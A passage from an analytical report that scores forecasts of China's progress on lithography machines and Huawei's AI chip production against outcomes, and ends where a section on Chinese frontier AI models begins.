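ASML's leaders have long expected China to build its own machines. In 2021 Peter Wennink, then chief executive, warned that export controls would push China to become self-sufficient, and that it would be able to do everything itself in 15 years. In January 2023 he said that if China could not buy the machines, it would take time but eventually succeed in developing them.

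Fouquet, his successor, gave the best-known figure in December 2024. Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind* quotes him, in translation, as telling the Dutch newspaper *NRC* that because of the ban on EUV exports, "China will lag 10 to 15 years behind the West." In April 2025 he said China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV technology. According to later reports, the Chinese prototype was already complete by then.

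In September 2026 Frank Rohmund, who runs the Zeiss business that makes ASML's optics, called 15 years a "reasonable estimate" of how long China would need to build its own EUV machine, but he cautioned that China's pace was hard to judge (권, 2026, *자이스 "中 EUV, ASML 따라잡는 데 15년…수출규제는 역효과"*). Two months later Fouquet repeated his estimate of 10 to 15 years on a podcast.

ASML has an interest in how people see the gap. It expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue, or around €9 billion, to come from China, where it sells no EUV machines. Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would block more of its DUV sales. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told reporters in October that the act would speed up Chinese development (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). Fouquet made the same argument and added that ASML had held nearly 100 percent of the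 Chinese lithography market for almost 30 years (凤凰网, 2026, *ASML CEO富凯*).

ASML can cite China's long lag to argue that selling it older machines is safe, and China's determination to compete to argue that a ban would backfire. Both claims may well be true, but ASML would have reason to make them even if they weren't.

### A lag is not a forecast

To say that China is 10 to 15 years behind is to compare its present position with ASML's past. How long it will take to catch up depends on its speed. If pace is the number of years of ASML's progress that China covers in one year, then:

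years to reach ASML's present level = lag ÷ pace

years to reach parity = lag ÷ (pace − 1)

If China were 12 years behind ASML and advanced at the same pace, it would reach ASML's present level in 12 years but would never catch up, because ASML would also have advanced by 12 years. At twice ASML's pace, China would reach ASML's present level in 6 years and catch up in 12.

News reports often confuse how far China lags with how long it will need to catch up. *Tom's Hardware* follows Fouquet's remark about a lag with its own estimate that a Chinese EUV industry will take 10 to 15 years "at best." In November 2026 he again spoke of a lag, but the headline of 凤凰网's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026) gives 10 to 15 years as the time China still needs to catch up. *EUV-Lithografie-Technologie* (2026), a German report, makes the opposite error. Rohmund was asked about the time needed to develop a machine,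 but the report describes him as putting China 15 years behind.

Fouquet gave the same figure in 2024 and 2026. If it was exact both times, China had a pace of 1 over those two years. But the figure is a range five years wide, which is too imprecise to establish that pace, and its repetition resembles the "five years" that American forecasters kept giving for the Soviet bomb.

### What China has built

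In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese government project coordinated by Huawei had finished a prototype EUV machine early that year. The machine produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025) summarizes the Reuters report.

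Former ASML engineers, working under aliases, built the Chinese prototype with parts from older ASML machines and export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Reuters' sources said this would have been nearly impossible without the engineers' experience. China had been recruiting such people since 2019 with signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). The team could not get optics as precise as those from Zeiss.

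The next advance was in DUV. On July 27, 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai was making immersion machines, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. A Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna, founded in 2023, and said it had absorbed teams from two older Chinese companies. They were Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), long the country's main lithography company, and Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of a Huawei-backed toolmaker.

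DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that Aishengna delivered the first five machines and that chip factories were testing them. Some critical parts still come from abroad, mostly Japan. HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* notes that the machines trail ASML's in performance, reliability and build quality.

Five machines is a small number next to the 131 immersion machines ASML shipped in 2025, but a large factory could run on about 25. If each processed 140 wafers an hour and ran 70 percent of the time, and a 7 nm wafer needed 30 immersion exposures, 25 machines could handle nearly 60,000 wafers a month. Quality is therefore a bigger obstacle than the number of machines. JPMorgan's analysts similarly wrote that what matters is "yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs." Overlay is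 how accurately one exposure lines up with another, so poor overlay would hurt multipatterning most.

In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt EUV light source. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the company claims that 90 percent of the parts are Chinese and that mass production is three to five years away. The source has about 6 percent of the power of ASML's 2017 source, enough for perhaps ten wafers an hour in an otherwise similar machine. ASML had about 10 watts around 2012 and took some five years to reach 250, so Langdao Silex's schedule is not absurd for the light source alone, but the company would still need a lithography machine to use it in.

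Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that China publicizes such prototypes partly to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless. In Jo (2026), *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, he recalls that an earlier Chinese DUV machine attracted attention, but as far as he knows, no factory has used it in mass production.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast

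The AI Futures Project set out to estimate when China would reach two milestones: large-scale commercial use of Chinese DUV machines capable of 7 nm production, and of Chinese EUV machines capable of 5 nm or better.

It estimated each date in two ways. The industry method starts from the year China's efforts began and adds the time the world industry took to get from its first efforts to commercial production. The product method matches China's latest machine to an old ASML machine and adds the time ASML and its customers took to get from that machine to commercial production.

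| Milestone | Method | Time taken outside China | Starting point in China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV, 7 nm | Industry, early | 1988 to 2018: 30 years | 2002, SMEE founded | 2032 |
| DUV, 7 nm | Industry, late | 1991 to 2018: 27 years | 2011, first SMEE machine of a comparable type | 2038 |
| DUV, 7 nm | Product, early | 2007 to 2015: 8 years | 2025, Yuliangsheng prototype | 2033 |
| DUV, 7 nm | Product, late | 2007 to 2018: 11 years | 2025, Yuliangsheng prototype | 2036 |
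| EUV, 5 nm | Industry, early | 1997 to 2020: 23 years | 2015, "Made in China 2025" plan | 2038 |
| EUV, 5 nm | Industry, late | 1997 to 2020: 23 years | 2021, serious effort begins | 2044 |
| EUV, 5 nm | Product, early | 2008 to 2020: 12 years | 2025, EUV prototype | 2037 |
| EUV, 5 nm | Product, late | 2006 to 2020: 14 years | 2025, EUV prototype | 2039 |

The resulting dates are 2032 to 2038 for DUV and 2037 to 2044 for EUV. The AI Futures Project calls these base rates, a starting point that other evidence should move earlier or later. The dates rest almost entirely on one company's history, and the ranges reflect only uncertainty about which years to count from.

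All the calculations assume that China moves at the pace of the original developers. The industry method can be checked against a past milestone, the first immersion machine. ASML shipped its first in 2004, 16 years after the first DUV research tool and 13 years after its own first DUV machine. Adding those periods to 2002 and 2011, respectively, puts the first Chinese immersion machine between 2018 and 2024. Yuliangsheng's prototypes reached SMIC for testing in 2025, so up to that point China was slightly slower than the method assumes.

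China's progress may be faster now. Samsung went from four years behind in memory chips to level in nine years, making about 1.4 years of progress per year. At that pace, the product method would give roughly 2031 to 2033 for DUV and 2033 to 2035 for EUV. China's toolmakers may be slower than Samsung, though, because they cannot freely buy the world's best components, whereas Samsung could buy the best machines.

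The AI Futures Project gives several reasons why China might move faster than ASML did. China knows which approaches worked, so it can skip xenon, which ASML tried before tin in its EUV light source. It can recruit ASML's engineers, steal designs and take apart the DUV machines it already owns. AI may also speed up software and simulation, though nobody knows by how much.

The reasons for delay lie with the toolmaker's suppliers and customers. ASML could rely on suppliers that already led their fields, such as Zeiss, and on chipmakers at the frontier. China's suppliers are newer, and its companies have less than 1 percent of the market even for DUV photoresist and have barely begun research on EUV photoresist. Chinese chipmakers have also avoided domestic lithography machines. A Chinese executive told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such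 a machine."

Export controls have made Chinese chipmakers less reluctant to use domestic lithography machines. A chipmaker that fears losing access to ASML has a reason to accept a worse machine and help improve it. Although the controls keep out the best equipment, they also give Chinese toolmakers the factories they lacked for testing their machines.

China could also avoid ASML's route, as builders of centrifuges avoided gaseous diffusion. Researchers at Tsinghua University hope to make EUV light with a particle accelerator. A machine from Hangzhou draws lines 8 nm wide with a beam of electrons, but CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* explains that it works point by point and is much too slow for mass production. Nobody has yet shown that either method can make chips quickly.

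### Whether the July news contradicts the forecast

*'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, presented Aishengna's machines as an embarrassment for a forecast the AI Futures Project had made barely a month before. The article's title misstates the forecast, which gave a range beginning in 2032, with the mid-2030s in the middle. The headline of James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, made the opposite mistake by giving the latest date, 2038, as the year in which China would complete a 7 nm machine.

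The July machines have not reached the forecast's milestone. There are about five of these 28 nm machines, and factories are still testing them. The forecast also allowed for similar machines, since it cited Yuliangsheng's aim of mass production "as early as 2027" and predicted that the product would resemble ASML's NXT:1950i of 2009.

The news justifies a small revision. If Aishengna's machine is as good as the NXT:1950i, which is a generous assumption, China reached ASML's 2009 level in 2026, a year ahead of that schedule. From 2009, ASML took six years to ship a machine capable of 7 nm, and TSMC took nine to use one commercially. The product method would therefore give 2032 to 2035 instead of 2033 to 2036. The forecast would be wrong if Chinese machines made 7 nm chips in volume before 2032.

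### Other forecasts

UBS, a Swiss bank, used patents to reach a similar view of EUV. In September 2026 its analysts judged that China's work on light sources and lasers was roughly where ASML's was in 2004, 15 years before mass production. At ASML's pace, China would reach EUV mass production in 2041. TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade* reports that UBS expects no viable Chinese alternative "within a decade." The forecast in the headline covers the period to around 2030, and the quoted one extends to 2036.

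UBS was more optimistic about China's progress on immersion DUV. It expected "high-volume manufacturing" in two to five years, or 2028 to 2031, which is earlier than the AI Futures Project's earliest date. The two forecasts may not conflict, because TNW's account of the UBS forecast does not mention 7 nm. It is also unclear whether "high-volume manufacturing" means making many machines or making many chips with them.

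The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which collects predictions from the public for the research institute RAND, defined its terms better. In late 2024 it asked two questions:

| Question | Deadline | Early November 2024 | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a Chinese organization produce immersion DUV machines "capable of high-volume manufacturing (at least 140 wafers per hour)"? | Before January 1, 2026 | 25% yes | 37% yes |
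| Will one produce EUV machines "capable of high-volume manufacturing (at least 90 wafers per hour)"? | Before January 1, 2030 | 32% yes | 45% yes |

The speeds were about half those of ASML's latest models, and machines for research or demonstration did not count. The full criteria for the first question are in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024). No Chinese machine is known to have met them by the deadline, so the forecasters were right to consider "no" more likely, though they gave "yes" more than a one-in-three chance. RAND did not score their answers, so they had little incentive to be careful.

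RAND also surveyed a panel of experts using the Delphi method, in which participants compare their reasoning and revise their estimates. The experts were slightly more accurate than the crowd, according to ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026). That comparison can refer only to the DUV question, since the EUV deadline is three years away.

Users of the forecasting site Metaculus were even more confident. In 2025 they gave an 80 percent chance that a Chinese immersion machine would be in volume production before 2028, and a 90 percent chance that a Chinese factory would use EUV in volume before 2033. The EUV question does not require a Chinese machine, so the answer could also be yes if the export ban ended. That may explain some of the difference from the AI Futures Project, whose earliest date is 2037.

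A 2021 CSET survey asked seven experts when China would have an internationally competitive lithography industry, a question too vague for their answers to be scored. More usefully, they rated skilled people as the most important thing China lacked, about as important as investment, blueprints and machines to inspect combined. China's EUV prototype supports that judgment, since it depended heavily on former ASML engineers.

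### Where the claims stand

| Date | Source | Claim | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Wennink, ASML | Under export controls, China can do everything itself in 15 years | Open until 2036 |
| January 2023 | Wennink, ASML | China will eventually build its own machines | Open; no date |
| November 2024 | RAND crowd | 63% chance of no fast Chinese immersion DUV machines before 2026 | Held |
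| November 2024 | RAND crowd | 55% chance of no fast Chinese EUV machines before 2030 | Open |
| December 2024 | Fouquet, ASML | China will lag by 10 to 15 years | Open; no date |
| April 2025 | Fouquet, ASML | China needs "many, many years" for EUV | Open; no number |
| June 2026 | AI Futures Project | 7 nm DUV in 2032–2038, EUV in 2037–2044 | Open |
| September 2026 | UBS | No viable EUV within a decade | Open until 2036 |
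| September 2026 | UBS | High-volume immersion DUV in two to five years | Open until 2031 |
| September 2026 | Rohmund, Zeiss | About 15 years for Chinese EUV | Open until 2041 |

None of the incumbents' claims has failed, but Fouquet's two claims are hard to test. His "many, many years" probably referred to a machine that chipmakers could use, and the prototype would refute it only if he meant a first demonstration. If his lag of 10 to 15 years referred to lithography machines, he may have underestimated it, because the AI Futures Project matches the Chinese prototypes of 2025 to ASML machines of 2006 to 2008, which implies a lag of 17 to 19 years.

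The clearest failures so far are on the Chinese side. A government roadmap called for domestic immersion machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. China missed the first target and, as of December 2026, has only a prototype EUV machine. heise's *Lithography systems* describes reports from 2025 that China would begin mass-producing EUV machines in 2026, but there is no sign that it has, with less than a month of the year left.

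## Chinese 7 nm chips and AI processors

SMIC reached 7 nm with DUV machines from ASML instead of waiting for Chinese lithography machines, and Huawei now sells AI processors that use SMIC's 7 nm chips. American officials have twice estimated how many of these processors Huawei could make in a year. The first estimate was probably much too low and the second much too high.

### The limit of October 2022

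The United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organizations, in May 2019. In 2020 it barred foundries that use American technology from making Huawei's chips, which cut the company off from TSMC. It added SMIC to the list that December. The October 2022 rules applied to all of China and restricted American equipment for any factory there making logic chips at 14 or 16 nm or below.

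TechInsights had identified SMIC's first 7 nm chip three months earlier, so SMIC was already past this limit. The controls could affect only how many such chips SMIC made and how much further it advanced.

Export controls did not stop SMIC from expanding. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) pointed out in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, a report from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, that ASML could still sell China the model of DUV machine that TSMC had used for its 7 nm process. Most of the other equipment for 7 nm also works for 28 nm, which the rules allowed. They alleged that SMIC was buying machines for 28 nm and using them for 7 nm.

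### "At scale"

Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone went on sale on August 29, 2023, while Commerce Secretary Raimondo was visiting China. SMIC made the phone's processor, the Kirin 9000S, on an improved 7 nm process called N+2. Patel, Ahmad and Xie judged the chip to be about level with Qualcomm phone processors that were one or two years old.

Three weeks later Raimondo told Congress that there was no evidence of Chinese 7 nm production "at scale." Whether that was true depends on what counts as evidence. A week before she spoke, Patel, Ahmad and Xie had argued that SMIC's yield, the share of its chips that work, was good. Sources in China had told them that the process left about 0.14 defects per square centimeter, roughly twice TSMC's rate on comparable processes. They also noted that the circuits looked clean in TechInsights' pictures and that phones with the chip differed little in performance,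 which suggested that SMIC was not relaxing its tests to pass weak chips. They admitted that none of this was "bullet proof."

A simple formula converts defects into yield:

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × chip area in cm²)

At 0.14 defects per cm², 87 percent of phone chips with an area of 1 cm² would work, whereas some commentators had put SMIC's yield at 10 percent. Only 39 percent of AI processors would work at the same defect density, because they are much larger, at 6.65 cm². Evidence that SMIC could make phone chips in volume was therefore weaker evidence that it could make AI chips in volume.

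Patel, Ahmad and Xie thought SMIC could fairly easily reach 30,000 wafers a month at 7 nm. In 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of the year, which is production at scale in the ordinary sense. Anyone who took Raimondo's statement as reassurance about the next few years would have been misled, although it was not a forecast.

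### SMIC's newer nodes

The Kirin 9030, which appeared in Huawei phones in late 2025, uses SMIC's next process, N+3. Epoch AI puts N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimeter, about half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia is using for its Rubin chips. It expects the following process, N+4, to be about 20 percent denser. It thinks that without EUV machines, SMIC will get no further than the equivalent of 5 nm before the end of the decade, and TSMC's processes will stay about twice as dense.

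In 2023 Patel, Ahmad and Xie forecast that Huawei and SMIC would have a "true 5nm based chip" in 2025 or 2026 if export controls did not change. They described such a process as having over 130 million transistors per square millimeter. Epoch AI's figure for N+3 is lower, but Huawei's roadmap gives 155 million for its 2025 phone chip, perhaps because Huawei counts transistors differently. The United States and the Netherlands tightened their controls after the forecast, so its condition was not met.

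Their cost estimate better explains why SMIC keeps going, because the increase is one that a government wanting its own supply can afford. They calculated that doing without EUV would raise lithography costs for a 5 nm process by 55 to 60 percent. Lithography is only about 30 percent of the total cost, so the whole process would cost less than 20 percent more, before counting any extra defective chips.

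### Kessler's 200,000

Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, gave Congress his figure of 200,000 Huawei chips on June 12, 2025. He meant it as an upper limit, according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*, a reprint of a Reuters report. Bloomberg Law adds that he expected most of the chips to go to customers in China. He also warned against a false sense of security, saying that China was "catching up quickly."

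Three months later, SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimated that Huawei's output of Ascend chips was 507,000 in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, and called the figure of 200,000 "significantly off the mark." Epoch AI later estimated 800,000 for 2025. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch AI uses some of SemiAnalysis's data. If they are roughly right, Huawei made about four times as many chips in 2025 as Kessler said it could.

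Kessler may have meant something narrower. A finished AI chip contains memory and one or more processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Huawei's Ascend 910B has one processor die and the 910C has two. Of the 805,000 chips in 2025, 653,000 were 910Cs, so the year's output contained about 1.46 million processor dies. The 2024 chips, mostly 910Bs, contained at least another half a million.

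SMIC did not make all of these. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC through a shell company, in violation of the export controls. Those dies could have supplied both years' output, even if packaging ruined a fifth of them. When TechInsights took apart a 910C in 2025, it found TSMC dies and Korean memory. Nobody outside Huawei seems to know how many of the finished chips contained SMIC dies, so Kessler's figure could have been right if he was counting only those chips.

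It would still have been a poor guide to what SMIC could make. A wafer fits about 80 of the 910C's dies, each 6.65 cm² in area. At a yield of 39 percent, about 31 of them would work, so making a million good dies a year would take about 2,700 wafers a month. That is 6 percent of the capacity SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have at the end of 2025. Even if the true yield was half that, SMIC would have needed only 12 percent.

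### Why memory is the bottleneck

By late 2025 Huawei was short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rather than processor dies. Manufacturers make HBM by thinning memory dies, stacking them and connecting them with tiny vertical wires. One bad layer can ruin the stack, so if each of eight layers had a 95 percent chance of working, only 66 percent of the stacks would work.

Washington announced controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on December 2, 2024, but did not require full compliance until the end of the month. Patel and colleagues calculate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates. Altogether, China had acquired 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors, which use eight each.

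China's HBM industry is just starting. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, was using 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and would use 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. CXMT already makes ordinary memory in large quantities, so it has wafers to convert, but it needs more equipment and practice. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November 2026 that no Chinese manufacturer was yet producing HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping what it called its own HBM without saying who made it.

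In 2025 SemiAnalysis concluded that without more foreign HBM, Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026. It expected CXMT to produce enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million:

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary low-power memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 430,000 |
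| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

SemiAnalysis was nearly right about Chinese HBM, but Huawei found a way to use less of it. Half of the year's chips use a slower, cheaper kind of memory that CXMT can make in quantity. SemiAnalysis had dismissed this option as unsuitable for the leading AI models. With the slower memory, data reaches the processor at half the rate it does in the 910C, so Huawei designed the 950PR for processing users' prompts, which takes a lot of calculation but moves less data than generating the answers. Huawei changed the design to suit the parts it could get, as India did when it could not buy the Cray it wanted.

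The last two rows of the table are the least certain. Epoch AI calls its estimate of smuggling "highly speculative," and Downing's report casts doubt on the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM. If neither group of chips appeared before the end of the year, the total would be about 1.2 million.

### Yield and packaging

Huawei has also made its processor dies smaller to get more working ones from each wafer. The 910C's two dies are 6.65 cm² each, and the 950's are about 4 cm² each. By the formula above, at 0.14 defects per square centimeter, the smaller size raises the yield from 39 to 57 percent but leaves less room for circuits.

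Packaging is a smaller problem for now. Chinese companies have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades, and most of the tools for joining dies face no export controls. But Huawei is relying on packaging for much of its future progress. It plans to quadruple performance between the 950 and the 970, which is due in late 2028. SMIC's process will become only about 20 percent denser in that time, so most of the gain will have to come from bigger dies or from more of them in each package. Every additional part makes the package more likely to fail, and a failed package wastes the good dies and scarce memory inside it.

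*Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that, at its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters, but admitted that it could not meet demand.

### The White House estimate for 2026

In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200, a more powerful chip than the controls had permitted. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) reports that he saw less risk in the sale because Huawei already offered systems of comparable performance. Tom's Hardware reports that American officials had concluded Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. Huawei itself reportedly planned to make 600,000.

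Epoch AI's estimate for the 910C is 430,000, so the officials' estimate was probably at least four or five times too high. All types of Ascend together come to only 1.5 million. In six months, the government's estimates had gone from probably too low to too high, and the second had helped to justify a change of policy.

The officials had also found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72. Both systems connect many AI chips so that they work together, but Huawei's has 384 chips and Nvidia's has 72. If the two systems perform equally, each Ascend chip has less than a fifth of the performance of an Nvidia chip. That may not matter much to a customer with enough Ascends and electricity, but it is a serious problem for a country that cannot make enough chips.

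John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, made this point in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, but he also understated China's own capability. He wrote that it was "far from clear" that China could make the 910C "at scale, or even at all" without foreign dies (House Select Committee on China, 2025). SMIC was already making Ascend dies by then, though the 910C still needed foreign memory.

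Kessler does not seem to have updated his own figure. His prepared testimony for a July 2026 hearing, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), gives no estimate of Huawei's output. At the hearing he confirmed that Chinese firms had bought some H200s but said there had been "very few shipments," according to FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026).

### How far Huawei is behind Nvidia

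Counting chips makes Huawei look closer to Nvidia than it is, because Nvidia's chips are faster. Epoch AI therefore converts both companies' chip output into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could do the same amount of arithmetic. The H100 dates from 2022, and Huawei's Ascend 950 has about half its arithmetic speed.

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia ÷ Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
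| AI chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| Total H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million | 26 |

Huawei's total of 880,000 is 3.8 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, it would be no more than 6 percent.

The 950DT could, however, equal Nvidia's B300 in memory speed per dollar, since it moves data to and from memory at half the speed and may cost half as much. Huawei also connects far more chips into one system than Nvidia does, which makes up for some of their weakness. But its software is much less mature than Nvidia's. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips and could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers. Huawei's practical disadvantage is therefore probably greater than the hardware comparisons suggest.

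The gap also depends on what counts as Huawei's own production. With only Chinese HBM, and without the slower memory, Huawei's 2026 output would be almost 200 times smaller than Nvidia's. Epoch AI breaks this down into two factors, usable HBM and the amount of computing power that each company gets from a gigabyte of it:

- In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, and 73 × 2.7 is about 200.
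- In 2028 it will have 11 times as much and get 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte, and 11 × 9 is about 100.

China's HBM supply should therefore grow quickly, but Nvidia's chips should improve so much that Huawei gains little from it. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese manufacturers in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would produce only 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

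### Huawei's plans to 2031

Epoch AI also considered an optimistic case for 2030, in which Chinese memory makers use 18 times as many wafers for HBM as at the end of 2026. Huawei might then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, or 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028. Nvidia's output will presumably be higher still by 2030. But Huawei's output would be 14 to 20 times its 2026 level, so a country can acquire a great deal of computing power while remaining far from parity.

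Huawei's long-term plan is to stack processor dies, which it calls LogicFolding. SMIC cannot make much smaller transistors without EUV machines, but two layers can fit nearly twice as many transistors into the same area. Huawei is starting with phone chips, and reports that the first one with partial stacking has 54 percent more transistors per square millimeter and uses 41 percent less power. It aims to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031.

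Phone chips are a sensible place to start stacking dies because they are small and run cool. If 70 percent of 1.37 cm² phone dies work, both dies will work in 49 percent of two-die stacks. At the same defect rate, only 12 percent of 8 cm² AI dies would work, and both would work in fewer than 2 percent of stacks. Huawei can avoid much of this loss by testing the dies before joining them, but it would still discard most of the AI dies. Heat is also a problem, because an AI chip uses hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip.

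Huawei's first Ascend chip with stacked dies is due in 2030, while Nvidia reportedly plans to stack dies in 2028, on TSMC's 1.6 nm process. Epoch AI thinks that Huawei may eventually catch up with Nvidia but is unlikely to do so by 2030. This infeasibility claim has not yet been resolved. The forecast relies heavily on Huawei's published roadmap, and Huawei has already brought one chip's release forward. It also assumes that China will not have its own EUV machines in time to help.

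### Who benefits from which claim

Nvidia has the clearest financial interest in the debate. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued for years that China could win the AI race and that chip controls have backfired. The Straits Times' *Everything Jensen Huang said about China is out the window* (2026) says no American argued harder for selling AI chips to China, with billions of dollars at stake. Unusually for an incumbent, Nvidia gains by calling its rival Huawei strong, because if China can make good chips anyway, a ban on Nvidia's costs America sales and achieves little.

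Huang argues more specifically that restrictions help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Developments in the Chinese market support this argument. In June, Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (2026) described the two Chinese designers as set to dominate the country's AI servers while Nvidia retreated. By the autumn, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said that Ascend was outselling Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). But Nvidia has largely left that market, so Huawei can lead it without matching Nvidia's chips. Patel and colleagues also note that China's drive for self-sufficiency began before the controls, so selling it more Nvidia chips might not have stopped Huawei.

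At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying to justify his sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The hearing was mainly about smuggling, and Huang denied knowingly selling to smugglers (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). That dispute concerns where Nvidia's chips went and provides little evidence about how good Huawei's are.

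Supporters of controls have reason to stress the American lead, because a large lead suggests that the controls work. Feith (2026), a former White House official, testified in *AI and the American Dream* that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times more powerful than Huawei's. Feith also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei would produce 1 to 2 percent as much advanced computing capacity as the United States in 2026. This is lower than Epoch AI's 3.8 percent, partly because it compares Huawei with all American production, not just Nvidia's.

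The policy a speaker favors doesn't reliably predict whether they will describe China as strong or weak, though. In 2023 SemiAnalysis wrote that the export controls were failing and called for stricter ones because China was advancing so fast. In 2025 it wrote that the controls were working and called for strict enforcement because China was short of HBM. Both assessments may have been fair at the time, but a claim that China is strong can be used to argue for tighter controls as easily as for allowing Nvidia to sell to China.

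### Scoring the claims

SMIC was making 7 nm chips by 2022 and making them in volume by 2025 at the latest. No American official is known to have said that SMIC could not make them at all, so there is no claim to score for first production. SMIC has not caught up with TSMC, and Huawei has not caught up with Nvidia.

The volume claims concern quantities in a given year rather than dates, so they have no lead-time ratio. The 2026 results are provisional because the year is not over.

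| Date | Speaker | Claim | Milestone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Raimondo | No evidence of 7 nm "at scale" | Volume | Not a prediction |
| June 2025 | Kessler | At most 200,000 Ascends in 2025 | Volume | Failed for finished chips (about 800,000); unknown for chips with SMIC dies |
| September 2025 | SemiAnalysis | Under 1 million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM | Volume | Probably failed, because of the slower memory |
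| December 2025 | White House officials | "A few million" 910Cs in 2026 | Volume | Probably much too high (about 430,000) |
| December 2025 | Moolenaar | "Far from clear" that China can make the 910C | Volume | Too hedged to score |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | Huawei unlikely to catch Nvidia by 2030 | Parity | Open |

SemiAnalysis's claim fails only narrowly. Epoch AI estimates that 990,000 of the chips have Chinese memory of either kind, just under the million. Another 280,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled before 2025, which SemiAnalysis had expected to be gone by then.

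## Frontier AI models: from "hopeless" to months behind

Huawei's 2026 output of AI computing power is about 4 percent of Nvidia's, yet the best Chinese AI models trail the best American ones by only months. In June 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience in New Delhi that it was "totally hopeless" to compete with his company on training foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. He was answering a narrow question, though people often cite the remark as a failed prediction.

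### The question about $10 million

Rajan Anandan, a former head of Google India, had asked whether a small Indian team with about $10 million could build such a model. According to DailyAI, Altman replied, "You shouldn't try, and it's your job to like trying anyway," and said he believed both.

The head of the Indian technology company Tech Mahindra wrote on Twitter that he accepted the challenge. Altman replied that his words had been taken out of context. Business Today (2023) quotes him as saying the question was about competing with $10 million, "which I really do think is not going to work." Storyboard18 reports that he made much the same defense when he returned to Delhi in February 2025, and that he still thought it expensive to stay at the frontier of pre-trained models. OpenAI stood to gain if investors believed that few companies could afford to compete with it, though that does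 not make his answer wrong.

### What DeepSeek did

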